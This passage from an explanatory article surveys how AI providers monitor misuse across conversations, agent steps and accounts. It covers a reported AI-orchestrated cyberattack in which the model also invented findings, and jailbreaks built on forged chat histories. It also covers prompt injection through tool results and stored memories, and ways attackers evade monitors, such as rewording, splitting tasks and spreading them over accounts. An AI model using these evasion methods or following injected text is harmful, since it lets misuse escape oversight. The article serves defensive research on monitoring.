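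Others were harsher. The researcher Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who want "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, according to The Stack's *backlash over anthropic ai cyberattack paper mounts*.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the surrounding software, which was the hardest part, and had reviewed Claude's output before the next stage. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes invented findings, including login details that did not work. Klein said the company had shared indicators of compromise privately with partner organisations.

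The dispute over autonomy matters little for monitoring, because the requests passed through Anthropic's service in pieces regardless of how much of the work people did. The missing detail matters more, because without it outsiders can't tell whether better monitoring of single sessions would have caught the operation sooner.

Similar cases soon followed. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists 37 group labels of the same kind under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

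### Histories that the client supplies

A monitor can also misjudge a conversation because some of its turns were fabricated. When the client sends the whole history with each request, invented earlier replies can lead a model to continue as if it had already agreed to help. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) reports that most providers relied on client-supplied histories at the time, and recommends keeping the history on the server or signing it. A provider can also refuse assistant text that the client has written in advance.

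| Remedy | Known use | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the history on the server | ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot | Gradual escalation in a real conversation |
| Sign the history | Anthropic, for the model's thinking | Invented replies, if only the thinking has a signature |
| Refuse pre-written assistant text | Anthropic, for the start of the next reply | Invented replies earlier in the history |

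One way to sign a conversation is to compute a short code for every turn *n*:

*t*ₙ = MAC(secret key, *t*ₙ₋₁, user message *n*, reply *n*)

Only someone with the secret key can produce a message authentication code (MAC). The client returns the codes with the text, and the provider recomputes them. Changing a reply at turn 2 invalidates that turn's code and every later code that depends on it.

*VCT* (2026) proposes a fuller system of verifiable transcripts. An exchange enters the record only after the server has returned the reply, so an invented reply has no valid entry. The system is also meant to reveal whether the provider has altered or deleted part of a user's conversation.

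Anthropic has partly adopted the idea for Claude's thinking. Its newer documentation, *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, describes this thinking as tied to the model and the conversation. A related rule, preserved thinking, concerns keeping the thinking consistent between turns. Anthropic applies it to every API account that uses Claude Mythos 5.2 or Fable 5.2, but for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

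Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, in a copy from 2025, recommended that developers write the opening of Claude's reply themselves to control its format. But by June 2026, the API rejected such requests for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the error message reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a user's complaint on Google's developer forum, the conversation must end with a user message. This rule applies only to the last message, so it doesn't rule out invented replies earlier in the conversation.

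Signing every reply would inconvenience honest developers, who shorten old conversations, insert sample answers to show the format they want, and move conversations from one company's model to another's. A provider could sign its own summaries and mark everything else as unverified, but the model would then have to treat unverified text with suspicion without ignoring it.

The weak point may also be a business that builds on the model. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites a study of 17 chatbot plugins used by more than 10,000 websites. Eight sent conversation histories without protecting them from alteration, which made injected instructions three to eight times as successful. For open-weight models, Microsoft considers the problem hard to solve completely, because the user controls the software around the model.

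Giovanny and colleagues' check on stored history detected all 126 alterations for each model they tested, with no false alarms. But a signature proves only that the text is unchanged, so a Crescendo conversation passes the check, as does an invented dialogue that the user types into a single message.

### Agents and text that no user typed

An agent's context window also fills with web pages, emails, program output and memories saved from earlier sessions. A monitor that reads only the user's messages misses all of this.

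An agent may take hundreds of steps within one turn, and a check at the end of the turn would come too late to stop any of them. For agents, turn-level monitoring therefore has to mean a check at every step, or at least before every consequential action.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measure whether monitors raise the alarm in time. They define a harm window:

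*W* = [*E*, *O*(exec)]

*E* is the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful, and *O*(exec) is the tool call that completes the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and passes on the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would disrupt still harmless work, and an alarm at message 71 would be too late.

The benchmark has about 6,200 simulated runs. In some, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool result contains a malicious instruction. The table gives results with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight Google model, as the monitor. The timed columns show the share of harmful runs in which the monitor first raised an alarm inside the window, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless runs.

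| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided tasks, AUC | Divided tasks, timed | Injected instructions, AUC | Injected instructions, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message, for its action | 0.904 | 33% | 0.921 | 62% |
| Whole run, for the intent of the requests | 0.960 | 17% | 0.521 | none within the limit |
| Whole run, for the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 43% | 0.985 | 95% |
| Quotations selected from the run | 0.953 | 50% | 0.990 | 90% |

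The second monitor was little better than chance on injected instructions. In the harmless comparison runs, the agent receives the same kind of malicious text but ignores it, so a monitor has to use the agent's actions to tell the runs apart. Having the monitor judge the agent's action fixed this and barely reduced its performance on divided tasks.

Most of the badly timed alarms on divided tasks came too early, and some were triggered by preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. Even when the agent refused at the first harmful step and no harm occurred, monitors that judged actions flagged 28 to 48% of runs with most of the models tested. These alarms interrupt a user whom the agent has already refused.

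These figures are optimistic in some respects. Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same runs they used for scoring, and fixing them beforehand lowered the timed share on divided tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. One model wrote every run, and nobody designed the attacks to evade the monitors. The monitors were also allowed up to 10% false alarms, far more than a provider could accept for ordinary traffic.

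Systems need to check where stored memories and retrieved documents came from. In experiments by Giovanny and colleagues, classic filters that look for suspicious patterns flagged 35 to 50% of harmless sessions. With software that separated instructions by source, models adopted false claims at most 1.2% of the time, and there were no false alarms. But when the injected instruction lacked the usual marks of a command, the models adopted the false claim almost half the time, about as often as without the defence.

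When a false claim was spread over several harmless-looking fragments, no check on individual fragments caught it. This is the memory equivalent of a divided task. Giovanny and colleagues recommend monitoring the whole course of events to detect such attacks.

### A record for each account

The simplest way to connect separate conversations is to keep a record for each user. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tried giving a classifier the user's latest requests, up to 100 of them. This failed when harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of that set. They then kept the 30 most suspicious requests from the user's history, however old, and had a model judge them together.

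Suppose 20 of a user's 400 requests are part of a harmful project. If those 20 are evenly spread, the latest 100 requests include only five of them, while a list of the 30 highest-scoring requests has room for all 20. But if the scoring model rates a tenth of the 380 harmless requests above the harmful ones, those 38 are enough to fill the list, and every harmful request drops out.

With this record, the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, rose from 0.71 when classifying separate requests to 0.86 when classifying users. A smaller guard model that the researchers had trained on examples of the same attack rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large amounts of harmless filler still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every classifier they tried.

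Outsiders can't easily tell whether a chat service keeps such records. *The Violation State* (2026) reports triggering copyright refusals in 30 separate ChatGPT sessions and seeing no warnings or added scrutiny in later ones. It suggests that ChatGPT's safeguards work only within a session. The test covered only copyright, though, and a company might well track requests about weapons or cyberattacks more closely, or act over longer periods.

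An attacker can also get around an account record by opening more accounts. If an alarm requires ten suspicious requests, an attacker with 100 to send can stay below the limit by spreading them across 12 accounts. Identity or payment checks could make each new account slower and more expensive to open, which would force the attacker to do more of the work from each one. None of the researchers discussed here measured how much such checks help.

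### Linking accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tried to find related requests without knowing who sent them. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the conversation so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It compares the embedding with the centres of existing groups of similar conversations from all accounts, and adds the conversation to the nearest ones or starts a new group.
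4. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough moderate signals, a language model reads the most suspicious related conversations together and decides whether to allow the request.

Comparing each request with the group centres takes less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of simulated traffic.

The researchers tested the monitor on hacking exercises that one model had divided among agents on separate accounts. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

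| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The linked monitor did better at both scales, but attacks were harder to find among more harmless conversations. The larger example has 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a 1.47% false-positive rate means wrongly refusing about 400 harmless ones. Attacks are probably even rarer on real services.

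Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and groups. They found that rewording could scatter one attack across several groups, and that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response, but still conclude that a determined attacker can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

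In the same exercise, the monitor unexpectedly flagged requests from people developing ordinary jailbreaks more often as they tried more variants in new sessions. Longer activity within one conversation stopped improving detection after the first few thousand tokens. Linking sessions might therefore counter Crescendo retries that a block on one conversation can't prevent, although the researchers did not test Crescendo.

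### Signals between companies

Linking accounts within one company does not reveal the parts of a task that go to a competitor. Companies already share some information. Microsoft told other AI vendors about Crescendo soon after its researchers discovered the attack, so that those vendors could check their own systems. As Klein said, Anthropic sent traces of the GTG-1002 operation to organisations with which it has information-sharing agreements.

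Both examples involve sharing information about an attack after someone had found it. To detect a divided task while it is under way, companies would have to match suspicious requests almost immediately. Neither company has published figures on how many attacks its sharing prevented. Some groups may also avoid the companies that monitor most closely. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for a state-sponsored group to use Claude when it could have built a private system.

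### Privacy

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as an ethical question. The objection is stronger when monitoring extends across conversations. A record kept for each account retains a person's words after they have moved on to something else, and a monitor that links different users' conversations may show those words to a system assessing a stranger's conversation. A list of a user's most suspicious requests also concentrates sensitive material. The list for the nurse who asks about overdoses would consist largely of those questions.

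A provider can reply that software does nearly all the reading and that the design limits how much is read. The linked monitor compares conversations closely only in the few cases that look suspicious, and a record of 30 requests is much less than a full history. A provider could also keep such records only for the gravest harms, much as Anthropic's classifiers focus on weapons. These limits reduce the intrusion, but a wrongly flagged user may still have a person read their conversations or lose their account. *The Violation State* says ChatGPT's apparent lack of account records protects users from lasting false flags, but acknowledges that it also lets people repeat violations by starting new sessions.

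Deleting records sooner would improve privacy and might reduce false alarms, some of which came from old ambiguous examples in the two-month exercise, but it would also help an attacker who is willing to wait. The remedies for invented histories involve a similar choice. The provider can store conversations on its server, or it can sign the text, let the customer keep it, and verify it when it comes back. But a provider that deletes the text after each request can't compare it with the next part of a divided task when that part arrives from another account.
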